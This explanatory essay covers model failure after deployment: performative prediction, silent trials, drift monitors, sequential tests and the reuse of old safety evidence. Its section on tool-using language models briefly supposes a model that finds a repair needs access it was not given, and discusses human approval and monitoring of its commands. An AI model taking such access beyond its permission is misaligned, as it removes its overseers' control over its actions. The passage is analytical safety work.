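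Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital might respond to the apparent decline by updating or abandoning a good model. They did not simulate an update, but the example shows how one could go wrong. Suppose the hospital gives extra treatment to patients whose predicted risk is above 40%. A model retrained on the new records estimates a 30% risk for patients like the flagged 100, so it stops flagging them. Without the extra treatment, 60 of every 100 such patients deteriorate. The next retraining puts their risk back at 60%, and the cycle repeats, even though each model fits the data it was trained on.

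The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a harmful model can keep looking accurate. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment from 100 patients because a model predicts that they won't benefit. If 40 would have survived with the treatment but only 5 survive without it, the records show only the 5 survivors, and it looks as if these patients never had much chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when this can happen, and finds that a decline in a model's ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones may even be a sign that it is doing good. Whether a model's score holds steady or falls is therefore not enough to judge it by once people act on its predictions.

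A new model may inherit this problem from an old one. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version and notes that family doctors can already see the third version's scores and may act on them. If they do, patient records show the risk that remains after doctors respond to those scores. If the fourth version is trained on these records and replaces the third, it could underestimate the risk for patients whose admissions the doctors had been preventing.

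This problem does not affect the site vehicle's obstacle detector if annotators label its pictures, because a person in the picture is still a person after the vehicle brakes. But if the firm saved money by counting an alarm as right only when a collision followed, the training data would record every successful stop as a false alarm. The problem arises when labels record a later event that the model's output can change.

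### A formal account

A prediction that influences what it predicts is performative, in the term used by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary risk is an average over a fixed distribution P. Here the distribution depends on the model, so the researchers write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is

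PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

An old test set can't be used to estimate this for a new θ, because its data was gathered under a different model or before any model was in use.

Perdomo and colleagues' main example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. The numbers below fit a simple formula in their paper. Suppose that 70% of a group of risky borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that each point of predicted risk above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the true risk. The bank's first model predicts 70%, and the higher interest raises the true figure to 75%. A retrained model predicts 75%, which raises the true figure to 76.25%. With further retraining, both figures settle at about 76.7%. The prediction then matches the outcome it produces, so retraining no longer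 changes the model. They call such a model performatively stable.

A stable model needn't have the lowest performative risk. If the bank predicts a 90% default rate, the true rate becomes 80%. The prediction is 10 points too high, yet the average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because pushing more borrowers into default has made their behaviour more predictable. Low error after deployment is therefore a poor goal when a model can achieve it by changing what happens to people.

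Retraining settles if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, it may never settle. The hospital's 40% threshold breaks the last condition, since a tiny change in a predicted risk near 40% can determine whether a patient gets treatment. No prediction is stable in this case, because any figure above 40% leads to a true rate of 30% and any figure below it leads to 60%.

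Researchers have since extended the theory to several models that learn at once and to generative models trained partly on their own output. A later review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), reports that these generative models stabilize if their own output makes up a small enough share of the training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds similar patterns of stability when developers retrain language models. Stability does not guarantee quality, as the bank example shows.

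The vehicle on the building site also has a performative effect. After some weeks, workers learn that it stops for them, and they cross in front of it more often and at a shorter distance. If they cross twice as often and the miss rate stays at 2%, the vehicle fails to detect a worker twice as often per shift. The shorter distance also leaves workers less time to get out of the way when it fails. The summer pictures show neither change because they were taken when nobody relied on the vehicle to stop.

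### What a silent trial can show

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and the system records its answers, but nobody sees or uses them. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way.

This gives the cleanest measurement available for a warning model. The patients are current, the data arrive through the same connections the model will use later, and no alert has yet changed an outcome. The hospital can count the alerts per shift and check that they arrive in time. But the outcomes still reflect ordinary care, so a patient whom doctors rescue without the alert's help counts as a false alarm. If an older warning system is running at the same time, it also affects the results.

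A silent trial can't show whether doctors will believe the alerts, whether their treatment will work, or how staff will behave after a month of false alarms. The site vehicle's 198 false alarms in 10,000 images are only logged during a silent trial. Once the system is connected to the brakes, false alarms at that rate could stop the vehicle every few minutes, or much more often if each image triggers the brakes separately, and someone may be tempted to disconnect the system.

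The gap is wider for the model that steers the truck. A silent trial compares its steering with the driver's in the situations the driver gets into, so the rate of disagreement it measures is the e in the bound eT². To be 95% confident that e is below 0.0001, the firm would need the model's steering to match the driver's on 30,000 independent pictures in a row, which takes well over 50 minutes of driving because successive pictures are nearly alike. Even at e = 0.0001, about one in ten drives of 1.5 kilometres would include an error, and the trial doesn't show what the model does after an error, because the driver was never off course.

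To observe that, somebody has to give the model some control. Engineers can start in a simulator, or release the system in stages with a driver ready to take over. A hospital that already uses a model can hide its alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, so that a small silent trial continues indefinitely. Ansari and colleagues object that hiding alerts may put those patients at risk once the alerts are part of normal care.

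### Language models that work with tools

A language model in a conversation has limited control over its next input, because a person writes it, often after noticing a mistake. When the same model works on a long task with tools, for example by searching files, running programs and sending messages, most of its inputs are the results of its own earlier commands. If it misreads an error message and edits the wrong file, its later steps start from a damaged project.

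Training a model to predict the next token of human text is a form of behaviour cloning, with the writers as the experts, so the results on imitation apply. Foster and colleagues found that length mostly did not affect errors on small language-generation tasks, though this was less clear than in their other tests. Rohatgi and Block's result is less reassuring for a model too small to reproduce its examples.

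Recovering from errors matters in long tasks. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right will complete a 200-step task without an error about 37% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it will finish without a lasting one about 90% of the time. A test on single questions measures how often the model gets a step right but not how often it repairs its errors, and text that contains only finished, correct work has few examples of such repairs.

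On-policy distillation is a counterpart to DAgger for language models. The model being trained (the student) writes its own answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) assesses each token given everything the student has written so far, including mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues compared their version of this method with ordinary training on the teacher's answers, using sums and school mathematics problems. Their version did about as well as ordinary training when the teacher was reliable, and far better when they made the teacher's output much more random.

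Those tests measure whether a student gets the right number, not whether a model trained to refuse dangerous requests in conversation will behave as safely with tools. Conversations alone may not be enough evidence of that, because the danger in a training conversation is usually in the user's message. In a long task, the user may ask only for a broken server to be repaired, and the model may find halfway through that the quickest repair requires access it hasn't been given. Nobody asked it to exceed its permission, so the situation may look unlike anything it learned to refuse. A series of commands may also be harmful even though each is harmless alone.

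The consequences of an error change as well. In a conversation, a person can read a wrong command to delete files and ignore it, but a model with tools can run the command and delete them. The model may produce the same words at the same rate in both phases, just as the obstacle detector missed the same 2% of obstacles with and without a driver on board. A low rate of harmful answers in conversation therefore can't be used to estimate the rate of harmful actions.

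Safety training may still carry over in part, since a model that has learned to recognise a dangerous aim in one form may recognise it in another. A developer can test how far it carries over only by letting the model work. One way is to give the model realistic tools in an isolated copy of a computer system, record whole tasks, and have reviewers mark each decision in the situation the model had reached. The developer can then use the marked decisions as training data, as in DAgger. Having a person approve each command the model proposes is more cautious, but it has the same limitation as the silent trial of the truck. If the person rejects every bad command, the record contains no examples of how the model behaves after one has run.

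## Can a harmful shift be detected in time?

A person who approves every action can stop a model's mistakes, but few owners can pay for that indefinitely. Most rely on a monitor, which runs beside the model and signals when its inputs, outputs or errors differ from what the owner expected. Some monitors compare batches of inputs or check inputs one at a time. Others estimate the model's accuracy without labels, or count its errors on a labelled sample. Only counting errors directly measures how often the model is wrong, but it is usually the slowest method.

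### Comparing batches of inputs

Suppose the construction firm calculates the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, of each of 500 summer pictures and 500 pictures from last night. For every brightness level, it finds the share of each batch that is darker. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 10% of the summer pictures and 70% of last night's are darker than 80, the statistic is at least 0.60. For two independent batches of 500 from the same conditions, it would exceed about 0.09 only one time in 20, so the firm can be confident that the brightness has changed.

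The test needs no labels, but it covers only the property the firm chose to measure. When loans have many recorded details, Rahman and Tabassum average the statistic over all the numerical ones and combine the result with a similar average for the categorical ones. A single number is easy to follow, but it can hide a large change in one detail. If the statistic rises by 0.6 for one detail out of 50, the average rises by only 0.012. The software library dashi instead compresses the data to two or three dimensions and maps the batches to show how far apart they are. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that the compression may lose some of the original variation.

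Large batches cause the opposite problem. With 50,000 pictures in each, a gap of 0.009 is enough to count as a real difference, even if slightly cloudier weather caused it. The test shows that the pictures differ, but it doesn't show whether the detector makes more mistakes on them.

Input monitoring works best when the firm already knows the miss rate in each condition, as it does for the second version of the obstacle detector. If the firm notices that night rain has become more common, it can calculate, before labelling any winter pictures, that the overall miss rate has risen from 1.45% to 4.6%.

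### Large but harmless, or harmful but invisible

Comparing inputs would detect many shifts that do little harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a small network on clean pictures of handwritten digits. They then gave it altered pictures in batches of 50 and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points, with 50 runs for each kind of alteration. Motion blur and a zigzag line across the digit are easy to see, but neither consistently raised the error rate that much. The only alteration that consistently did was moving the digit within the frame, which looks like the mildest change.

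A larger experiment suggests how common harmless shifts may be. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, created 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. Even with the correct answers available, a test for a rise in average error raised an alarm for only 1,218 shifts (17%), and a test for more frequent large errors did so for 2,971 (41%). Retraining after every shift would often replace a model that was still working.

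Concept shift, the reverse case, can do harm without changing the inputs. When researchers switched definitions of sepsis in the nine-hospital study of Epic's second model, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85, but a comparison of the patient records would have found a distance of zero. Comparing pictures would not reveal the site manager's new rule about barrier tape either.

A monitor can also miss a shift because the firm starts it too late. Some tests look for a change within the incoming data rather than a difference from the training data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated one such test, a conformal test martingale, on a classifier whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when one class grew from 25% to 75% of cases. When the shift was present from the first case, the test did not detect it, because nothing changed afterwards. When 100 ordinary cases came first, it still missed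 the shift in most runs. A new phase often begins with a sudden shift like this. For example, if a firm starts such a test in winter, the test will compare winter nights only with other winter nights and will not detect that they are darker than the training data.

### Checking one input at a time

Engineers use out-of-distribution detection, which scores how unfamiliar each input looks, because comparing batches can't stop the vehicle in front of something it has never encountered. One common score is the highest probability the network gives to any answer, and engineers treat a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. Another is the distance between the network's internal features for the new input and those for the training examples. Engineers then choose a threshold, often one that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass.

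Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent criticism of these scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They tested 14 image-recognition models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar pictures pass. When the scores were based on the model's confidence, more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures also passed, on average. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another let through more than 90% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections.

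The onboard computer processes one picture every 200 milliseconds, or 18,000 an hour. Suppose one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 40% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of familiar ones. In an hour, it would flag about 7 of the 18 unfamiliar pictures and about 900 familiar ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be for unfamiliar pictures.

The scores fail because a network learns only what helps it tell its training classes apart. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to separate the two. The distance score distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Low confidence is also a poor sign of unfamiliarity, because confidence can be low for an ordinary photograph that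 shows several objects and so has more than one right answer. Confidence scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### Replies to the criticism

Supporters of these methods have proposed several improvements, and Li and colleagues tested the main ones:

- Adding the confidence and distance scores together helped on some data but had no clear advantage on others.
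- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated pictures improved the detection of most new classes. But it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes, which an owner would want the network to handle.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for things like the examples in it. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
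- Averaging over many plausible versions of the network became less useful as training data increased, because the versions came to agree.
- Larger models trained on more data did better. But on a hard test, even the largest had an error of over 5% that no score based on its features could remove.

These results are mostly about new classes of object, so they don't show that a simple check would miss a dead camera or a completely black picture.

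Hodge and colleagues make a more modest case for unfamiliar-input detection in their October 2025 review, which covers its use from a system's first specification to its daily operation. They treat it as one of several monitors, alongside those for sensors, timing and the model's outputs. They recommend that engineers set measurable targets for it, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. They also report that CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and text, was over 90% accurate at identifying unfamiliar pictures that closely resemble familiar ones. It needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but somebody has to think of them in advance.

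Hodge and colleagues share part of the criticism in their review, objecting that some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe". In one of their examples, a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings can then make its network very uncertain, even though ceiling color has nothing to do with collisions. They warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. Few of the papers they reviewed report how long the check for unfamiliar inputs takes, and fewer still consider the worst case, even though a slow check delays braking.

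The two positions are compatible. A detector that catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs can be worth having if its false alarms cause little trouble. But the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the inputs are familiar, and no evidence that the model's answers are right.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a well-calibrated model gives its answers an average probability of 90%, about 90% of them should be right. An owner could therefore watch the average probability instead of paying for labels. The difficulty is that a shift can leave a model wrong and still confident. Other methods use the rate at which several models disagree, or how much an answer changes when the input changes slightly. Amoukou and colleagues note that all of these depend on correlations that don't always hold, so they can't offer guarantees. Their own method trains a second model to predict the first one's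 errors:

1. Engineers train the second model on labelled data to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input.
2. On more labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that no more than 20% of the inputs above it turn out to have small errors.
3. In operation, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off.
4. It raises an alarm when that share has risen by more than chance would explain.

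The second model only has to separate large errors from small ones, so its predictions don't have to be accurate. In the tests on artificial shifts, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained a model for each American state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied it to data from the other states and from years up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1%. Any rise in error counted as harmful, however small, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered much.

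The method guarantees a limit on false alarms, assuming that the share of inputs with a small error but a high predicted error doesn't grow during operation. It doesn't guarantee that a harmful shift will be detected. The second model receives only the inputs, and it was trained to predict errors as measured by the old labels. After the site manager's new rule, it would still predict a small error for a person behind barrier tape, so the monitor would raise no alarm.

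### Counting errors on a labelled sample

Suppose the firm doesn't know that the second detector's miss rate has risen from 1.45% to 4.6%, and pays annotators to check a random sample of its pictures. The number of labelled obstacles it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 1.282 sets the chance of detecting the rise at 90%. With these rates,

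n = [(0.197 + 0.268) ÷ 0.0315]² ≈ 220.

The firm would expect about 3 misses among 220 obstacles at the old rate and 10 at the new one, and it raises the alarm if it counts 7 or more. The formula is approximate for such small counts. An exact calculation gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 88% chance of detection.

The annotators also have to check pictures the detector classified as clear, because its misses are among them. If one picture in 100 contains an obstacle, they have to check about 22,000 pictures to find 220 with obstacles. Those 220 also have to come from separate encounters, since 50 consecutive pictures of the same person are hardly better evidence than one. If the vehicle has 20 such encounters a night, collecting the sample takes 11 nights.

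| Rise to detect | Labelled obstacles | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's misses, from 1.45% to 4.6% | 220 | 11 |
| Detector's misses, from 1.45% to 2% | 4,700 | 235 |
| Obstacles missed by both detector and driver, from 0.145% to 0.46% | 2,250 | 113 |

The last row assumes that the driver spots nine in ten of the detector's misses, so the remaining failures are a tenth as common. Their rate still triples, but the firm needs ten times as many obstacles to detect the change. Collisions are rarer still, so counting collisions would take far longer to reveal it.

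Late labels delay the alarm further. If the annotators need a week, it comes after 18 nights instead of 11. By then, the vehicle has met 360 obstacles and missed about 17, instead of the 5 it would have missed at the old rate. An owner can pay for faster annotation, but that doesn't help when the label depends on a future event. The suicide-risk models predict attempts within the next year, so nobody can confirm that a patient made no attempt until the year is over.

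### False alarms, missed shifts and repeated checks

With a fixed number of labels, the firm can reduce false alarms only by missing more real shifts. The table shows this tradeoff for a single check on 220 obstacles.

| Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at the old rate | Chance of missing the rise to 4.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 22% | 2% |
| 7 or more | 4% | 12% |
| 10 or more | 0.2% | 44% |

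Repeating the check makes false alarms more likely. If the firm checks a fresh batch every 11 nights, it makes 33 checks a year. With the alarm set to trigger at 7 misses, the chance of at least one false alarm in that year is about 76% if the detector never gets worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same problem when they simulated a standard test that should give false alarms 10% of the time. The test kept to that rate when they ran it once, but the rate soon exceeded 10% when they repeated the test as new data came in. Requiring stronger evidence at each check fixed the false alarms but made the test less able to detect a real change.

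A sequential test is designed for repeated checks. The statistician Abraham Wald's classic version fits the obstacle detector well. The firm starts with a score of 1. For each obstacle the detector misses, it multiplies the score by 4.6 ÷ 1.45, or about 3.17. For each one the detector finds, it multiplies the score by 95.4 ÷ 98.55, or about 0.968. The firm raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the miss rate is still 1.45%, the factors average exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20, however long the test runs and however often the firm checks.

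If the miss rate is 4.6% from the start, the alarm comes after about 150 obstacles on average, and three misses among the first 17 are enough to trigger it. The guarantee means that more misses are needed at the 220th obstacle, where the score reaches 20 only with nine, while the single check needed seven.

This version assumes the firm knows the old rate exactly, but 1.45% is an estimate from 29 misses among 2,000 obstacles, and the true rate could plausibly be 2%. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas allows for this uncertainty by calculating an upper limit for the old error rate from the labelled test data. After each new label, it calculates a lower limit for the average error rate in operation so far, using a method whose limits hold simultaneously at all times. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance the owner has chosen. If the average error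 rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the owner might set at 5%.

The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, and for labels that arrive late or in batches. It requires independent cases and a limit on how large a single error can be. It doesn't cover how quickly an alarm follows a real rise.

A long good record can delay the alarm. After 1,000 obstacles at the old rate, Wald's score has typically fallen so low that it takes about 700 winter obstacles just to return to 1. One remedy is to start a new test at every obstacle and raise the alarm when any test reaches the threshold. The guarantee then becomes an average time between false alarms. To keep that average to at least a year, or 7,300 obstacles, the firm would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 7,300. It would then detect the rise to 4.6%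 after roughly 400 obstacles, or 20 nights.

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that such tests have not been widely adopted because research on them has typically overlooked requirements that are crucial in practice.

### What happens after the alarm

According to Hodge and colleagues, an alarm can call a human operator or switch the system to a safe fallback with reduced performance. In one fallback they describe, a program calculates which states a machine could reach in the next few moments and hands control to a separate safety controller if any of them looks dangerous.

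The response has to suit the speed and reliability of the monitor. If the site vehicle braked at every picture that looked unfamiliar, 900 false alarms an hour would stop it every four seconds. The firm could make the vehicle wait for three flagged pictures in a row before braking. If the pictures were independent, that would cut the false stops to about two an hour, but the vehicle would travel another 2 metres before reacting. Because successive pictures are much alike, false alarms would cluster and the real number of false stops would be higher.

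An alarm based on labelled errors comes too late to help anyone the detector has already missed, but the firm can act on it to reduce later misses. Suppose the firm needs 30 nights to collect data and retrain, and the vehicle meets 600 obstacles in that time. If the vehicle keeps running without a driver, about 28 of them go unnoticed. With a driver on board, who sees less well in rain at night, the number falls to about 5, which is still above the firm's limit. If the vehicle runs only in clear daylight with a driver on board, one obstacle in 1,000 goes unnoticed, which is within the limit.

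The owner of a system can decide in advance how to respond to a shift. Rahman and Tabassum propose a rule for loan models that combines a measure of change in the inputs with errors calculated from labels that arrive late. If the inputs have changed little, the lender does nothing. After a moderate change, it corrects the predicted probabilities if they have become inaccurate. After a severe change, it retrains the model, and also corrects the probabilities if the labels show a problem. On 1.35 million loans, the rule cut the cost of updates by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in how well the model ranked borrowers.

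The saving is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using data from 2010 to 2018, which a lender in 2010 would not have had. The rule also ignores a pure concept shift, because it does nothing when the inputs have changed little, even if the labels show that the model is failing.

A fallback can have its own dangers. The site vehicle can usually stop where it is, but a truck that stops on a haul road may be hit from behind, and a hospital that switches off a warning model needs staff who can watch the patients without it. If the firm has no driver to call back and can't afford to stop work, the vehicle will keep missing 4.6% of obstacles after the alarm.

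## How much new data is needed, and how much does the old data count for?

The firm has to collect winter images to bring the miss rate down again. It needs some to retrain the detector and others to test whether the new version is good enough.

### Data to learn from and data to test with

Engineers usually find out by trial how many images a detector needs to learn about night rain, because no formula gives the number. They train on 500 images, then 1,000, then 2,000, and stop when the score on images not used in training hardly improves. Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations*, describe a version of this for a satellite that will photograph the Earth. They split their images into blocks that stand for successive periods of the mission, train a model on the first few blocks and test it on the next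 one. They require the accuracy to level off above 70% as they add blocks.

The test images have to be separate because a model can do well on its training images just by memorising them. Using the test to choose between versions can also inflate the score. Suppose the firm trains 20 versions that each miss 1% of obstacles, and tests them all on the same 300 obstacles. Any one version has a 5% chance of finding all 300. If the versions made their mistakes independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one found all 300, and the firm would probably choose that one and report a perfect score. So the firm needs one set of images for training, another for choosing between versions, and a third that it uses only once, to test the chosen version.

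### Starting with no credit for the past

Suppose the firm ignores its old results and wants to show that the new version fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with an obstacle. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 encounters without a failure therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. At 20 encounters a night, that takes 150 nights. Testing against the firm's own limit of one unnoticed obstacle in 200 takes only about 600 encounters, or 30 nights. By the same reasoning, a maker of self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers do, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational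 Testing*.

The 95% describes the test and means that a system with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass it at most 5% of the time.

A system whose failure rate is below the limit can also fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a failure is only 22%. At 1 in 10,000 it is 74%. The firm can make such a result less likely by accepting up to one failure in about 4,700 encounters, or up to two in about 6,300, but it has to choose the rule before the test starts. If the version fails and the firm retrains it on the obstacles it missed, those obstacles become training data and the next test needs new ones.

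### What old results are worth under a new mix

Old results keep some value if only the mix of conditions has changed. The firm assumed that only the mix would change when it calculated that its second detector's miss rate would rise from 1.45% to 4.6%. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) uses the same calculation to compare a system's reliability in two environments.

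Suppose the firm has old results for 10,000 obstacles, 9,500 in clear daylight and 500 in night rain. To match the winter mix of 60% daylight and 40% night rain, it weights each result by its condition's new share divided by its old share. Each daylight result gets a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and each night-rain result gets 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8. The weighted average estimates the winter miss rate, but chance affects it more because the 500 night-rain results now have 40% of the total weight.

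The effective sample size is the number of new results that would give an equally precise estimate. If single results have a variance of v, the variance of the weighted average is v × Σw² ÷ (Σw)², where w is the weight of each result. The variance of a plain average of m new results is v ÷ m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)² ÷ Σw² = 10,000² ÷ 35,789 ≈ 2,800.

The old sample is therefore worth about 2,800 winter obstacles. Even that figure is too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both conditions. The second detector misses ten times as many obstacles in night rain, so its results vary more there. Allowing for this reduces the old sample's worth to about 1,500.

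The formula also shows which new data would help most. Another 500 obstacles in night rain would raise the effective sample size from about 2,800 to 5,050, while another 500 in daylight would add only about 15.

The old data provide no evidence about a condition they don't include, because there are no results to reweight. Suppose the winter mix is 55% clear daylight, 35% night rain and 10% snow, and the old data contain no snow. The formula then gives an effective sample size of about 2,900, slightly more than before, because it covers only the conditions the firm has tested. Daylight and night rain together contribute 4.05 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Snow could add anything from 0 to 10 points. If the firm tests 100 obstacles in snow and the detector finds them all, the miss rate in snow is probably below 3%, so snow probably adds at most 0.3 points.

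*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends that owners measure how far the mix has moved after deployment and which conditions nobody has assessed. According to the paper, deployment doesn't immediately invalidate all earlier safety claims, but none stays valid without reassessment.

Labelled test images are also easier to reuse than a record of safe operation. The firm can run a retrained detector on its old test images and get new results in an hour. But the nights its vehicle worked without a collision are evidence about the detector version in use at the time.

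### Partial credit for a clean record

Salako and colleagues think a record of safe operation from slightly different conditions is still relevant, if a little less so. They therefore consider IEC 61508, an international safety standard, too strict, because it accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Owners often treat the record as either fully valid or worthless after a change.

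Bayesian inference can give old data partial credit. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the evidence. Nobody knows enough to justify a complete prior, and when a system has had no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

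Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a self-driving car that stays in one city while the season changes. The old domain is autumn and winter, and the new one is spring and summer. Their assessor has three beliefs about the probability of failure per scenario, which is a short sequence of events in traffic:

- It is 80% probable that the old failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
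- It is 80% probable that the new failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- It is 90% probable that the new failure rate is no higher than the old one.

The third belief rests on evidence that adverse scenarios make up 9% of the new domain, compared with 14% of the old one. The assessor wants to claim that the failure rate in the new domain is at most 1 in 1,000. The theorem gives the lowest confidence in this claim that any prior fitting the three beliefs would allow after a given number of failure-free scenarios in each domain. In the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain replace about 120 in the new one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, adding the 1,000 old ones raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%.

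It is possible to check the last figure by hand, with a prior that has only four possibilities.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Probability before | Chance of no failures in 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 88.7% | 84.7% |
| 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30.1% | 4.1% |
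| Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

This prior fits all three beliefs. The claim is true only in the first and last rows, so the confidence after the evidence is 84.7%. The lowest confidence those beliefs allow can't be higher than that, so the published 89.9% seems too high unless the calculation used a further assumption. Salako and colleagues had already derived a formula for the same three beliefs, and it also gives 84.7%. By that formula, the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 160 new ones instead of 120. Either saving is small, since without the old record an assessor with the same 80% belief would need about 1,730 new scenarios to reach 95% confidence. The old record reduces this to about 1,570.

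### How the credit depends on the belief

The table uses the 2021 formula to show how many new scenarios the old ones replace, compared with starting afresh.

| Belief that the new domain is no worse | 1,000 old scenarios | 2,000 old scenarios | 5,000 old scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | None | None |
| 90% | 160 | 260 | 60 |
| 95% | 530 | 870 | 890 |
| 99% | 890 | 1,680 | 2,620 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

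The assessor's confidence that the new domain is no worse than the old one matters more than the length of the record. An assessor who is certain of this can count every old scenario in full, but a 10% doubt removes most of the credit. The paper's 90% confidence is a judgment informed by the drop in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, not calculated from it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that the benefit levels off as the old record grows. In the second row of the four-possibility prior, the old domain was perfectly safe and the new one is not. A clean old record is expected in that case, so it can't make the case less probable. The benefit can even reverse. At 90% belief, more than about 5,600 old scenarios leave the assessor less confident than starting afresh, because in the worst case such a good record suggests that the old domain was unusually easy.

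Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect for a self-driving car that moves from city A to city B after 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that city B is no worse needs another 19 million miles there. One who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, far more than the 69 million that were enough for city A. This is partly because the assessor has a direct belief about the car's safety in city A, but for city B has only a belief about how it compares with city A. They advise against simply discarding the old evidence and suggest comparing the results with and without it.

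The 2026 paper considers only a change of domain, with the car kept the same. The mathematics can also apply to a new version of a system, but then the assessor has to justify believing that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues point out that even a bug fix sometimes introduces new bugs. This belief is harder to justify for a retrained network, because copies trained on the same data can score equally well in one setting but differently in another.

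The construction firm has a more basic problem because its vehicle moved from summer to winter. It can't claim to be 90% sure that night rain is no worse than daylight, so its clean summer record doesn't count under this method. The method would be better suited to a move from winter to summer. Salako and colleagues discuss tests that make difficult situations more common than they will be in use, so that a good result supports a claim about easier conditions. If the firm tested a new version in winter first, the results could count towards approval for the summer.

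The old record also has to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs showing when a safety monitor was wrong, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Even with a full log, somebody has to judge some cases. If a car braked and nothing happened, they have to reconstruct from the recorded data whether it would have hit anything if it hadn't braked.

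### Releasing a system in stages

An owner who can't collect enough evidence before release can release the system gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence: tests on recorded data, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital copy of the real system, a silent trial, a limited release and a full release. The limited release, often called a canary, gives the new system control of a small share of the work. The full release comes only after engineers have tested the monitoring and checked that they can return to the old system.

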